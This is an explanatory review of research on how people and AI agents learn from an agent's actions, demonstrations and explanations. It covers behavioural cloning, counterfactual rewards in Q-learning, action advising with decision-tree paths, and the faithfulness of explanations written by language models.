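# Learning from an AI agent's actions: when people need explanations in words and when agents can do without them

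## Actions, demonstrations and explanations

An AI agent is a program or robot that observes a situation and chooses actions, such as a delivery robot, a chess program or a language model that operates a computer. An agent can leave a record of the situations it met and what it did in them. People who work beside the agent can learn from that record, and so can other agents that do the same job. A common claim is that people need someone to tell them in words why the agent acted, while another agent can learn from the record alone.

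Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, call it vital that agents in safety-critical settings can explain the reasoning behind their decisions to the people around them. Agents, however, can learn from a person's actions without being told the reasons for them. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, describes the usual procedure, in which a person steers a robot by joystick, a computer records each situation and the action the person took, and a learner trains on those records.

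*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes courses in which people learn how a robot behaves by watching increasingly difficult examples, with tests in between. *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021) reports on agents that typically struggled to learn what causes what until their training included explanations in language.

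### One episode in four forms

Suppose a hospital delivery robot carrying a parcel to a ward comes to a junction. The corridor on the left is open and would take 20 seconds, while the longer route on the right would take 60. The robot turns right, and a nurse who sees it wonders why. The robot's sensors have detected that the floor on the left is wet, and a cleaner has put out a yellow sign.

The state is the situation at one moment as the agent's inputs describe it. Here it includes the robot's position, its destination, a corridor with no obstacle, a wet floor and a yellow sign. (Strictly, the state is the complete situation, and the agent's partial view of it is an observation. Like many authors, Santana treats the two as one for simplicity.) The action is the right turn. The reward is a number the agent receives after an action that measures how well it is doing. This robot might gain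 50 points for a delivery, lose 100 if it skids and ruins the parcel, and lose 1 for every ten seconds on the way. A policy is the rule, learned or written, that the agent uses to choose an action in each state. The usual notation is $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$.

An intervention is an action by which an agent changes a situation, including advising or correcting another learner. For example, the robot intervenes if it signals to a second robot behind it to turn right as well. Specialists call it action advising when one agent tells another which action to take in its current state. The learner may also be human. *Socratic* (2025) presents a coaching program that watches a team of people at work and prompts them to pause and consider a better plan when the expected gain exceeds the loss from interrupting them by a set margin. An experimental intervention is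 an action taken to find out what causes what, such as pushing the yellow sign aside to see whether the wheels still slip.

The same turn can reach a learner in several forms:

| Form | The turn at the junction |
|---|---|
| State-action pair | At the junction, ward ahead, left corridor free, floor wet, yellow sign → turn right |
| Transition | The same state and action, then a reward of −1 for the first ten seconds, then the next state: in the right-hand corridor, 50 seconds from the ward |
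| Contrastive explanation | Right: 60 seconds, safe delivery, 44 points expected. Left: 20 seconds, one chance in ten of a skid, 33 points expected |
| Natural-language explanation | "The robot turned right because the floor on the left was wet and it might have skidded and ruined the parcel." |

A state-action pair shows what to do in a given state, but not why. If the sign and the water always appear together, they are confounded features, and no number of such pairs will show which one matters. This gap stays hidden until a pipe leaks and nobody has put out a sign. Handling that situation requires transfer, which means applying what was taught to situations that were not shown.

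A transition also records the consequence of the action taken, but not the consequences of the alternatives. The robot loses one point in the first ten seconds whichever corridor it takes, so this transition alone shows no benefit from turning right. A learner needs many transitions, including some from robots that went left and skidded, before the reason for the turn shows up in the rewards.

A contrastive explanation supplies the missing alternative. According to *Explainable AI* (2017), which points to work in the social sciences, most researchers on human explanation hold that every why-question has the form "Why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact and Q, the foil, is what the questioner expected. The nurse expected a left turn, so an answer needs to give only the difference between the two cases, which is often easier than listing every cause of the turn the robot made. A related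 kind, the counterfactual explanation, gives the smallest change in the state that would have changed the action (on a dry floor, the robot would have gone left). According to *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people often confuse the two kinds, though they are nearly the same when there are only two options, as at this junction.

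Contrastive explanations are not always better than complete ones. In the user study of *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022), people often preferred complete explanations, which never did worse when they were of a reasonable size. (Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from rewards.) Figures such as 44 and 33 points may also be less useful to a nurse than to an agent. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* cites earlier work in which people found raw rewards and costs overwhelming once the task became complex.

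The sentence omits the figures and gives one cause, the water rather than the sign. This resolves the confounding if the learner understands the sentence and the sentence is true, but neither is guaranteed. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes programs that fill in templates with the agent's own estimates of rewards and probabilities, and others that train on explanations people wrote for each state-action pair. People who explain an agent from outside are interpreting its behaviour and may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues likewise generate their sentences only from observed states and actions, and they call the results plausible. A plausible explanation may still lack fidelity, which is the accuracy with which an explanation portrays the agent.

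An explanation is information that links an action to a reason for it, and it can take forms other than words. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a long review of the social-science literature, treats explanation as a social exchange, fitted to what the explainer thinks the listener believes, and adds that this does not require natural language. The sentence "the robot turned right" describes an action but does not explain it, because it gives no reason.

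### Learning from actions without reasons

A demonstration is one or more state-action pairs shown to a learner as an example of what to do. Learning from demonstration means acquiring a policy from such examples instead of from trial and error alone, and its simplest version is behavioural cloning: train a model to predict the demonstrator's action in each state. When the possible actions form a list, Santana gives the objective as

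$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \ln \pi(a_i \mid s_i, \theta)$$

Here $s_i$ and $a_i$ are the state and action of the $i$-th of $M$ recorded pairs, and $\theta$ are the parameters of the policy, typically the weights of a neural network. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the sum as large as possible. If the untrained policy gives the right turn at the wet corridor a probability of 0.2, that pair contributes ln 0.2, about −1.61. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the pair contributes about −0.11. The logarithm turns a product of probabilities into a sum, which is easier to compute with, and does not change which parameters are best.

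The formula has no term for reasons or rewards, so the demonstrator's thinking can affect the result only through the actions. The actions are enough as long as the demonstrator acts well and the state contains what determined the action, but cloned policies can fail badly in states that the demonstrations did not cover. The method is still in use. *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026) states the same objective in its preliminaries.

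According to Billard, Calinon and colleagues (2008), in *Robot Programming by Demonstration*, learning from demonstration began in factories at the start of the 1980s, when engineers wanted to avoid programming industrial robots by hand. The engineers guided a robot through a job, stored its movements, divided them into sequences of states and actions, and turned those into "if-then" rules. Researchers gradually turned to machine learning to generalise from several demonstrations. An early success was the driving network ALVINN, which Pomerleau (1988), in *ALVINN*, trained on simulated road images. Pomerleau (1990), in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, reported that it could learn to drive a converted van in under five minutes by watching a human driver. In *Robot learning from demonstration* (1997), a robot arm could not swing up a pendulum just by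 mimicking the demonstrated motion, so it learned a reward function from the demonstration and a model of the task from its own repeated attempts.

Donald Michie coined the phrase "behavioural cloning" in 1993. The idea arose because experts often cannot put their skill into words. *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* (Bratko, 1997) describes eight students learning to balance a simulated pole on a moving cart, seeing only four bars on a screen and not knowing what they were controlling. Two students who had succeeded at least once then tried to write their skill down as a program. After about a week, none of their programs could do the task, although control theory offers a one-line solution. They reported that some of their decisions were reflexes they were probably not aware of. Later, one of them gave a learning program ten seconds from each of two recordings of his own control,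 and it produced several controllers that worked.

This is about as good as the evidence for wordless learning gets, but even here the program had help that the word "alone" leaves out. The student knew what the system was by the time he made the recordings, and he took special care to make them clean examples for a learner. He also had to tune the program to cope with inconsistencies in his own behaviour. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes a similar project in which three people each flew a simulated aircraft 30 times, yielding about 90,000 recorded events. The researchers divided every flight into seven stages, trained separate rules for each stage, and wrote by hand the code that decided when one stage ended and the next began. So although the autopilot received no explanations in words, its design included a good deal of human knowledge about what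 the pilots were trying to do.

### Performing a task and understanding an agent

Bratko separates two aims of cloning, which are to perform well and to make the operator's skill clear to a reader. The pole-balancing controller met only the first. It reversed its push about five times as often as the student did, so its success revealed little about how he balanced the pole. When Bratko replaced the exact numbers with coarse descriptions such as "pole rotating left", the learning program found short rules that a person could follow. Those rules did not specify exactly when to reverse the push, so they were not a complete controller on their own.

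The same split appears in research on people and agents. The nurse needs to know which way the delivery robot will go, and perhaps when to stop it, but she doesn't need to steer it. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) considers an operator who can take over from an agent at any time. An operator who cannot predict the agent's actions may step in too seldom, or when there is no need. Researchers therefore usually test people on predicting, judging or describing an agent. They usually score agents on the reward they collect and on how many examples they need, which can be far more than a person needs. Hillier, Tan and Jiang (2024), in *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents*, note that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained on over 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while an average twelve-year-old has encountered roughly 100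 million.

Even among people, the choice of test matters. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), 124 people watched an agent play a simple strategy game. Some saw bars showing the rewards the agent expected, some saw maps of the inputs that most affected its estimates, some saw both, and some neither. Those who saw both described the agent significantly better afterwards than those who saw neither. But success at predicting the agent's next move varied markedly from one decision to the next, and no group showed signs of improving during the session.

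Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked 100 people to work out which of four goals an agent was pursuing in the video game Ms. Pac-Man. People were right 53.0% of the time with a video of the agent's decisions in a similar situation, and 28.7% of the time with a sentence naming the agent's next action, where guessing would give 25%. The sentence did not describe the goal, so the result does not show that explanations in words are worse in general. If the test had been to predict the next action, the same sentence would have stated the answer. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such tests have to exclude explanations of that kind. They also object to the habit of asking people whether they understood. The Ms. Pac-Man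 results support this objection, since people's ratings of their own understanding did not correlate with their accuracy.

Comparisons between people and agents carry the same risk in a stronger form. Suppose a second robot trains on the corridor record and turns right at every wet floor with a sign, while a nurse who has watched the same turns cannot say what the first robot is avoiding. This does not show that the nurse needed an explanation and the second robot did not. She might also have turned right at those junctions if someone had asked her to steer, and nobody asked the second robot what the first was avoiding. *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (2024) tested both learners in one experiment, but it measured different abilities by scoring a simulated robot on its performance and its human teachers on predicting the robot's actions and goals.

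The material can also differ. Hillier and colleagues observe that human demonstrations typically come with explanations and narration, so a person who learns "by being shown" has often been told a good deal. Interpreting an experiment on either half of the claim therefore requires knowing whether the learner was a person, an agent trained from scratch, or a language model already trained on a large share of human writing. It also requires knowing what material the learner got, whether the wordless version was really free of words, and how many examples the learner needed. The result also depends on what the learner knew beforehand, what the people who prepared the data put into it, and whether the learner was tested on doing the task or on predicting, judging or describing the agent that did it.

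## A game-playing agent taught with counterfactual rewards instead of sentences

In *Learning from Explanations and Demonstrations*, Tulli, Wallkötter and colleagues (2020) used one artificial agent to teach another and compared demonstrations with explanations. The agents exchanged no words, and an explanation was a set of numbers giving the rewards the teacher would have received for other moves. They called it a pilot study, and it was small even for 2020, with a student that stored everything it learned in a table instead of a neural network. That simplicity makes it possible to write out exactly what the student received and how it used it.

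### The game, the teacher and the student

The agents played a two-player game based on Papy's Minicomputer, a teaching aid that introduces children to arithmetic without words. Each board stands for one decimal digit and has four squares worth 1, 2, 4 and 8. Counters on the 4 and the 2 make 6, and moving the counter from the 2 to the 8 makes 12. Tulli (2020) calls the game Minicomputer Tug of War in *Explainability in Autonomous Pedagogical Agents* and describes it as zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss.

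The teacher, or "explainer", had a model of the game and chose its moves by minimax search to a depth of three. It looked three moves ahead and picked the move with the best outcome, assuming its opponent would always make the reply that was worst for the teacher. It was also the student's opponent and did not learn during the experiment.

The student used Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning. A Q-learner keeps a table with one number, $Q(s,a)$, for each state $s$ and action $a$. The number estimates the total reward from taking that action and playing as well as possible afterwards. Each transition changes one entry:

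$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, and the term with "max" is the highest table entry for any action in that state. The discount $\gamma$ was 0.99, so a reward one step later counted for 99% as much. The learning rate $\alpha$ was 0.8, so each update moved the entry 80% of the way to the new estimate.

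To give demonstrations, the explainer picked ten states at random, chose an action in each, and used its model to compute the reward and the next state. The student received each full transition (state, action, next state, reward), not just the state-action pair, and applied the update above. The student couldn't use the fact that an expert had chosen the action, because the formula doesn't depend on who chose it. It would have updated its table in the same way for a bad move as for a good one. Behavioural cloning, by contrast, learns only from the expert's choices.

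Each explanation started from the game's actual state. The explainer computed its own move, with the reward and next state, and then picked up to three other moves at random. It simulated each one and gave the student the alternative move, the state it would have led to, and the difference between its reward and the actual move's.

### One explanation, step by step

Suppose the board shows 6 and the explainer moves a counter from the 2 to the 8, making 12, for a reward of 2. (The rewards and table entries in this example are invented.) Moving it to the 1 instead would have made 5, for a reward of −1. The reward difference in the explanation is −1 − 2 = −3. The student adds this to the explainer's reward, gets 2 − 3 = −1, and updates its table as if it had made the alternative move itself.

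Say the student's table has 0 for the explainer's move and 4 for the alternative, so the student would have chosen the alternative. The best entry in the table is 3 for the position that follows the explainer's move and 1 for the position that follows the alternative. In every condition of the experiment, the student updated its table after the explainer's actual move:

$$0 + 0.8\,[2 + 0.99 \times 3 - 0] = 3.976$$

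This is still slightly below 4, so the student would still choose the alternative. The explanation adds a second update:

$$4 + 0.8\,[-1 + 0.99 \times 1 - 4] = 0.792$$

Now the student prefers the explainer's move, and it didn't have to try the worse one to find out.

For human listeners, the paper offers a template sentence with a slot for each item. Filled in for this example, it would read roughly: "I am moving the counter to the 8, which would give me 2 points and lead to 12, because moving it to the 1 would lead to 5 and earn 3 points less." The paper describes the numbers as an agent's equivalent of this sentence.

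The content is the same, but the student does not use it as a comparison. Adding the difference back to the explainer's reward recovers the alternative's own reward, so the contrast cancels out before any learning takes place. The student then learns from an ordinary transition for a move that nobody made. The experiment therefore compared two ways of choosing transitions, using either the teacher's preferred moves in random states or random other moves in states that came up during play. It could show which selection taught the student faster, but not whether an agent benefits from receiving a reason. The alternatives were also random moves, whereas a person asking for an explanation would have had a particular alternative in mind.

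### Four conditions and an unconfirmed hypothesis

Tulli and colleagues trained the student 100 times in each of four conditions. Each run ended when the student had seen 100,000 examples, counting its own moves, demonstrations and explanations together. Because a taught student received several examples per step, it reached this limit after far fewer steps of play:

| Condition | Examples per step | Steps in 100,000 examples |
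|---|---|---|
| Own experience only | 1 | 100,000 |
| With demonstrations | 11 | about 9,100 |
| With explanations | up to 4 | 25,000 or more |
| With both | up to 14 | about 7,100 or more |

The researchers expected the student with both kinds of help to learn fastest, and all three taught students to learn faster than the self-taught one. They measured how many examples the student needed to reach a given win rate against the explainer, averaged over ten games at a time.

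The student with explanations needed the fewest examples to win most of its games. Demonstrations gave a slight advantage, mainly early in training, and combining the two brought no improvement. The authors concluded that, overall, the data did not confirm their hypothesis, and they suspected that the form of the demonstrations and explanations mattered less than other settings of the learning method. They reported averages without a statistical test, so even the advantage of explanations is tentative.

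The game also left little room for teaching to help. The student began to outplay the explainer after fewer than 250 examples (about 23 steps with demonstrations), or 0.25% of the total. After that, the explainer may not have had many good moves left to show.

The authors suggest that combining explanations with demonstrations may have brought no extra benefit because having both sources misled the student. A simpler possibility is that the demonstrations crowded out the explanations. In the explanation condition, up to three in every four examples came from explanations, but in the combined condition it was at most three in 14, because ten were demonstrations. If explanations taught more per example, adding demonstrations to a fixed total would dilute their effect. Counting steps of play instead of examples would also make all the taught students look better, since they had played much less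 by the time they had seen the same number of examples. Which count is fairer depends on whether trial and error is a greater burden than running the teacher's simulations. Trial and error does little harm in a board game, but a robot may break things while it learns.

The experiment supports the claim that agents can learn without words, but not the stronger claim that a record of states and actions is enough, because the student also received rewards, played its own games, and had a teacher that could calculate the result of any move. The student could learn the game without a teacher, so teaching could at most reduce the number of examples it needed.

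The study had no human participants, so it didn't test the first half of the claim. Tulli and colleagues thought that extending their findings to people would require a collection of natural-language explanations written by humans, and that testing the effect on human learning would require long-term studies. They also doubted that the template would work in more complex games such as Hex, a board game with around $10^{92}$ states. They feared that counterfactuals in words would become probabilistic there and overload the listener.

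In a companion study, *Explainable Agency by Revealing Suboptimality in Child-Robot Learning Scenarios* (Tulli, 2020), seven-year-olds learned a zero-sum game together with a robot. According to Tulli's earlier outline of the project, the robot said that it was still working out how to play, chose at random a move other than the best one, and then compared its move with the best one. The children thus heard about the best move, whereas the artificial student received random alternatives. The study found only a trend towards a positive effect on how difficult the children thought the game was to learn. Because the two studies measured different things, they cannot show whether children or agents gained more from counterfactuals.

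### A short list of decisions passed to new agents

In *Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory*, Blakeman and Mareschal (2022) also taught agents without words, but gave them a summary of a whole task before they started. Their teacher combined a neural network, which estimated how good each state was, with a small memory of individual states. During training, the memory came to hold the states whose values the network estimated inaccurately, each with a separate value estimate. The closer the teacher came to a stored state, the more weight it gave to the stored value.

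After training, the teacher performed the task once more without learning. The researchers recorded each memory it used, along with the action it took, the stored value and the weight. They kept only memories with a weight above 0.5. If the teacher had used a memory several times, they kept only the use with the highest weight. This left a short list of states, actions and values in the order the teacher used them. New agents of the same design started with this list in their memory, and training could not overwrite it. Agents of other designs could adopt the listed action and value whenever they came close enough to a listed state.

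The first task was to cross a grid to a goal while avoiding squares that carried a penalty. The researchers trained 12 agents for 1,000 episodes on each of two grids. They then gave the best agent's list to 12 new agents, which solved both grids in about 250 episodes. Lists taken from the best agent earlier in its training also sped up learning, but the agents that received them typically performed worse in the end. The entries were fixed, so these agents could not unlearn the habits of a half-trained teacher.

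To test whether the selection mattered, Blakeman and Mareschal gave a control group a "shuffled" list, with the same number of memories picked at random from those the teacher had used. On the grids, this group did only slightly worse than the group with the selected list and learned much faster than agents without a list. Most of the benefit on the grids therefore came from having some of the teacher's memories, regardless of which ones.

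The second task, mountain car, was harder. A car with a weak engine starts between two hills and must rock back and forth to build enough momentum to climb the right-hand one. Fifty agents that received a list learned faster and earned more on average than 50 that did not. But the best agents in the two groups reached about the same level, so the list made an existing solution easier to find but did not lead to a better one. This time, the shuffled list did much worse than the selected one. The paper's explanation is that a few random memories cannot cover the larger range of possible positions and speeds.

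Whether such a list counts as an explanation is debatable. The authors compare it to a cake recipe, which gives the main steps but does not say why the cake needs a raising agent. Nothing in the list links an action to a reason, except perhaps the value attached to each state, so it is closer to a well-edited demonstration. The values may account for much of the benefit, and the authors suggest they are one reason random memories helped. No group received the actions without the values, so the experiment cannot show how much state-action pairs alone would have helped. The authors also call the lists readable for humans, but they based this on their own inspection of the plots and did not test it on other people.

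### When the agent has to infer the rewards

In both experiments the teacher supplied rewards or values. Often nobody can do this, because people know what they want a robot to do but cannot put a number on every outcome. Inverse reinforcement learning addresses this problem by inferring a reward function that would explain a set of demonstrations.

Tulli's research moved in this direction with a doctorate, completed in March 2023, on explanations as learning signals for agents. It aimed for learning closer to asking "why should I do that" than to mapping states to actions. Tulli has since released code for a paper on contrastive examples in inverse reinforcement learning, and for a multiplayer game with a chat window for collecting counterfactual explanations from people. The pilot study had lacked explanations of this kind.

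Rewards are hard to infer because many reward functions fit the same demonstrations. *Masked IRL* (2025) describes a method that uses a person's instruction to narrow them down. A language model reads the instruction and marks which parts of the state are irrelevant, and training then discourages the learned reward from depending on those parts. When the instruction is vague, the language model uses the demonstrations to clarify it.

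Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, send the words in the opposite direction, from the learner to its teacher. In their example, a person shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table and concentrates on keeping it upright. The cup passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot cannot tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy with the cup to attend to it. The authors model the probability of a demonstrated path $\tau$ as

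$$P(\tau \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\right)$$

where $\phi_i(\tau)$ measures a feature of the path, such as closeness to the laptop, $\theta_i$ is how much that feature matters to the person, and $\beta_i$ is how consistently the person attended to it. Only the product of $\beta_i$ and $\theta_i$ affects the probability. A feature that matters a lot but got no attention ($\theta_i = 2$, $\beta_i = 0$) gives the same product, zero, as one that got attention but does not matter ($\theta_i = 0$, $\beta_i = 1$). More demonstrations made in the same way would not settle the question.

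The robot looks for features that vary widely from one demonstration to the next. It compares this variation with simulations where a robot did or did not take the feature into account. A language model helps pick out features that people are likely to care about. The robot then tells the person, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations with that in mind. When it combines the old and new demonstrations, it weights each set according to the features that received attention.

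In simulation and in a user study with a real robot arm, Merker and colleagues found that the robot recovered the intended rewards significantly better with these targeted requests than with random requests or more data. People also gave more informative demonstrations after hearing what the robot was unsure of than after watching it move or receiving no guidance. The robot still learned the person's preferences from actions, but the actions were better because the person had been told in words what to show.

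## The same explanation given to an agent and to people

A teacher agent can also suggest actions while a student practises, which is called action advising. Each piece of advice pairs a state with an action and gives no reason. Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017), in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, argue that actions are the only prominent unit of knowledge that can pass between all kinds of agents, including people. For example, a video game's hint system can suggest a move to a player, but it cannot transfer its internal numbers to them.

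The teacher usually has a budget, which is the number of times it may give advice. A common rule is to spend it only where the choice of action matters:

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a) > t$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the teacher's reward estimate, as in Q-learning, and $t$ is a threshold. At the hospital junction, the delivery robot expected 44 points from turning right and 33 from turning left, a difference of 11. On a dry floor, turning left would be worth 48 points, only 4 more than turning right. With a threshold of 10, a teacher robot would give advice when the floor is wet and save its budget when it is dry.

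These estimates are correct only if the student keeps acting as the teacher would, and students often don't. Fachantidis and colleagues give the example of a person who plays Pac-Man from moment to moment, just trying to survive. A hint that is part of a long-term plan may be useless to this player, who doesn't know the plan and won't carry it out.

A student can store advice and reuse it, but in the simplest methods only when exactly the same state recurs. This may happen on a small grid, but hardly ever does when the state consists of continuous measurements such as speeds and angles. *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a shift from fixed-size stores of advice to trained models of the teacher. In *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), for example, the student trains a model on the advice it has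 received and follows the model's predictions when they are certain enough. Accepting less certain predictions lets the student reuse advice more often, but less accurately.

Other methods group similar states so that they can share advice. Liang and Cruz (2026), in *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, point out that one of these methods sorted a household robot's camera images into only four groups, so very different situations could share the same advice. In their own method, the student compares situations using a network trained to predict the teacher's action from the last 16 states. They report faster learning early in training, especially in complex tasks. Advice can therefore spread to new states without an explanation, so explanations have to be compared with these methods as well as with plain memory.

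### Advice with a decision path attached

In *Explainable Action Advising for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Campbell and colleagues (2022) had the teacher send an explanation with each action. The teacher is a neural network, and it is hard to tell what its choices depend on, so they distil it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. The distillation program repeatedly collects states, records the network's action in each, and trains a tree to predict those actions. It samples a state more often if the worst action there would greatly reduce the reward. After several rounds, it keeps the best tree.

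For any state, the tests from the top of the tree to the action form a decision path. Suppose the delivery robot's state has ten yes-or-no features, and its tree first tests whether the left floor is wet. If it is, the tree tests whether the right corridor is free, and if so the action is to turn right. The teacher sends:

*left floor wet, right corridor free → turn right*

The student starts with an empty tree and stores this path. If the teacher later advises it to wait because the left floor is wet and the right corridor is blocked, the student finds the last test that the two paths share and adds only the new branch. Its tree gradually becomes a partial copy of the teacher's.

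Ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 states. A stored state-action pair covers one of them, but this path covers 256 because the other eight features can take any value. The student can therefore turn right in a different part of the hospital, at night, or when nobody has put out a yellow sign.

At each step, the student first looks for a stored path that fits its state. If it finds one, it follows the stored action with a probability that falls during training, so it can eventually outperform its teacher. If it finds none, the teacher may give advice, provided it has budget left and is confident enough. Otherwise the student follows its own policy. The teacher can also send an action it is unsure about without the path, so the student tries it once but does not store it.

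The path is a limited explanation. It identifies the features that lead to the action but leaves out consequences such as skidding. It can also identify the wrong feature. If the water and the sign are confounded, the tree may test for the sign, and the student would then learn the same error. In effect, a path gives the student a summary, in one message, of what the teacher does in many states.

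Guo and colleagues tested the method in three simulated games. In the search-and-rescue game, an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats the victims, some of whom are under the rubble.

| Task | Advice budget | Training episodes | Runs | Compared with advice without paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 10 | 10,000 | 5 | Faster learning |
| Football, two against two | 300 | 2,000 | 5 | Slight improvement |
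| Search and rescue, 4 rooms | 100,000 | 16,000 | 5 | Faster learning |
| Search and rescue, 14 rooms | 100,000 | 16,000 | 3 | Faster learning |

Ten pieces of advice helped a lot in Pac-Man because every game began in the same state. The researchers suspect that football was too simple to leave much room for improvement. In Pac-Man and the 14-room game, students with paths also learned faster than students that stored bare state-action pairs. Two of the three methods of storing pairs eventually matched the results with paths, but took considerably longer. A teacher that had learned when to give advice needed nearly 12,000 episodes to train its student in the 14-room game, compared with 6,000 with paths, though the researchers were able to run it only once.

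These results show that a path is more useful than a memory of exact states. The comparison did not include a student that uses a trained model to imitate its teacher's advice, so the results do not establish whether a path is also more useful than other ways of generalising.

A path can also help a student recognise advice that does not apply. If the teacher learned in a different environment, the student rejects any path that tests a feature missing from its own environment, and rejects advice when its state contains a feature the teacher never encountered. The researchers trained a teacher in four rooms without rubble and had it advise students in four rooms with rubble. All the students with paths reached the best possible reward within 10,000 episodes. Students that started from scratch, or from a copy of the teacher's network, did not do so consistently.

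The paths may have contributed little to the rejection, so this result may be weaker evidence for explanations than it looks. The teacher had never encountered rubble, so none of its paths could mention it. A student given only the advice could have followed the rule "ignore the teacher in rooms with rubble" and rejected the same advice. Guo and colleagues did not test such a student. They designed the method with human students in mind too, but left for later work whether people could understand the paths.

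### A decision path turned into sentences

Four of the same researchers took up that question in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025). Their method distils the agent's policy into a decision tree, then extracts the path for the action in question. A program translates each test on that path into a short statement and gives the list to a language model, along with a description of the game and three example explanations by a human expert. The language model then writes an explanation in ordinary sentences.

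One of the expert's examples comes from Pac-Man. The path has eight tests: there is food to the south, but none to the north or west; a wall to the east, but none to the north or west; and no ghost to the south or west. The action is to move south. The expert explains that Pac-Man moved south "because there is food in that direction and no ghost", which made it a safe way to increase the score. This explanation keeps two of the eight tests and adds a purpose, increasing the score, that is not in the path. The expert supplied that purpose from knowledge of the game, and the example encourages the language model to do the same.

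A language model can easily mistake an agent's purpose when it has to work it out from the agent's actions. The researchers asked GPT-4 to explain moves that an agent might make either because it was exploring or because it was on its way to rescue someone. When the agent was exploring, GPT-4 identified this in 90% of 20 explanations if it was given the path, but in none if it was given a sample of the agent's state-action pairs instead. It treated an agent in a rescue game as though it was trying to rescue people. The samples were small (an earlier version by Zhang and colleagues could fit only five pairs in the prompt), so larger ones might have helped.

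The study with people had 29 participants, mainly university students. Each watched an animation of the medic or engineer without being told its strategy and predicted its next move. They then read an explanation of the latest move, marked anything that seemed false, and predicted again. The explanation came from one of four sources: the new method, a language model with sample state-action pairs, a template that put the whole path into words, or a human expert. In a separate task, they compared pairs of explanations and rated which was more helpful.

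People predicted significantly better with the new method than with the template, the explanations based on sample pairs, or no explanation. The three odds ratios were about 4, 14 and 18, but the main text and the appendix differ on which ratio belongs to which comparison. For someone who would otherwise be right half the time, an odds ratio of 4 means being right 80% of the time, and 18 means about 95%. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the new method and the human expert's explanations, but people preferred the expert's.

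The comparison with the template matters most here because both explanations came from the same path and both were in words. A complete list of tests was evidently less useful to people than a few relevant ones with a likely goal. The study cannot separate the effect of leaving tests out from the effect of adding a goal. Prose is also not always the best form for people. In *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023) showed 231 people a self-driving car's policy in different formats. Participants rated text as more usable but predicted the car's behavior better from a tree diagram. However, *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) reports better predictions from simplified text among people with little computer science experience.

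Some of the explanations contained invented facts, such as a victim in an empty room. Participants' marks were not significantly related to where these facts were (odds ratio 1.62, p = 0.609), and the authors conclude that people cannot reliably detect them. The data are too imprecise to settle this, because the reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.26 to 10, which is consistent with both no ability and considerable ability to spot false statements. The interviews are more informative. Some participants recognised that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy and still liked it at least as much as the alternative, because it could have been true of some other agent.

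### When a fluent sentence gives the wrong reason

An explanation can cite only real facts and still misstate why the agent acted. Suppose the floor is wet and the robot turns right, but its policy responds only to the yellow sign. The explanation "It turned right because the floor was wet" would be plausible and well written but wrong. It would lack fidelity, which many researchers call faithfulness.

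An explanation from Zhang and colleagues' method can be unfaithful because the tree differs from the network or because the sentence differs from the path through the tree. The trees chose the same action as the original policy 83% to 100% of the time in search and rescue, but only 78% of the time in Pac-Man. The system withholds an explanation when the two actions differ, which removes some errors, but a tree can still choose the same action as the policy by testing the wrong feature. Zhang and colleagues accept that faithfulness isn't guaranteed and argue that an explanation only needs to be faithful enough for its purpose. They compare this to the way people predict what pets will do by attributing beliefs and wishes to them.

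How faithful an explanation needs to be depends on what people will use it for, and the tests of faithfulness reflect this. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what a model will do on related inputs. By this test, the sentence about the wet floor works as long as water and signs appear together but fails when a pipe leaks and there is no sign, so the result depends on which related inputs are chosen. Admoni (2026), in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, instead compares how much each feature influenced a language model's decision with how much it influenced the explanation. How closely the two matched was largely unrelated to whether the model's answers were correct.

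A model can give a correct reason that is not the reason it acted on. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a language model had to judge whether and why to intervene. The type of intervention named in its reasoning matched the correct one 37.8% of the time before training and 47.4% afterwards. The paper cautions that this does not show the reasoning became more faithful, since a model can learn to give the right reason without having acted on it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a stricter standard for agents that write their reasoning before they act, under which the written reasoning must be a cause of the action. Checking this means altering the reasoning and seeing whether the action changes.

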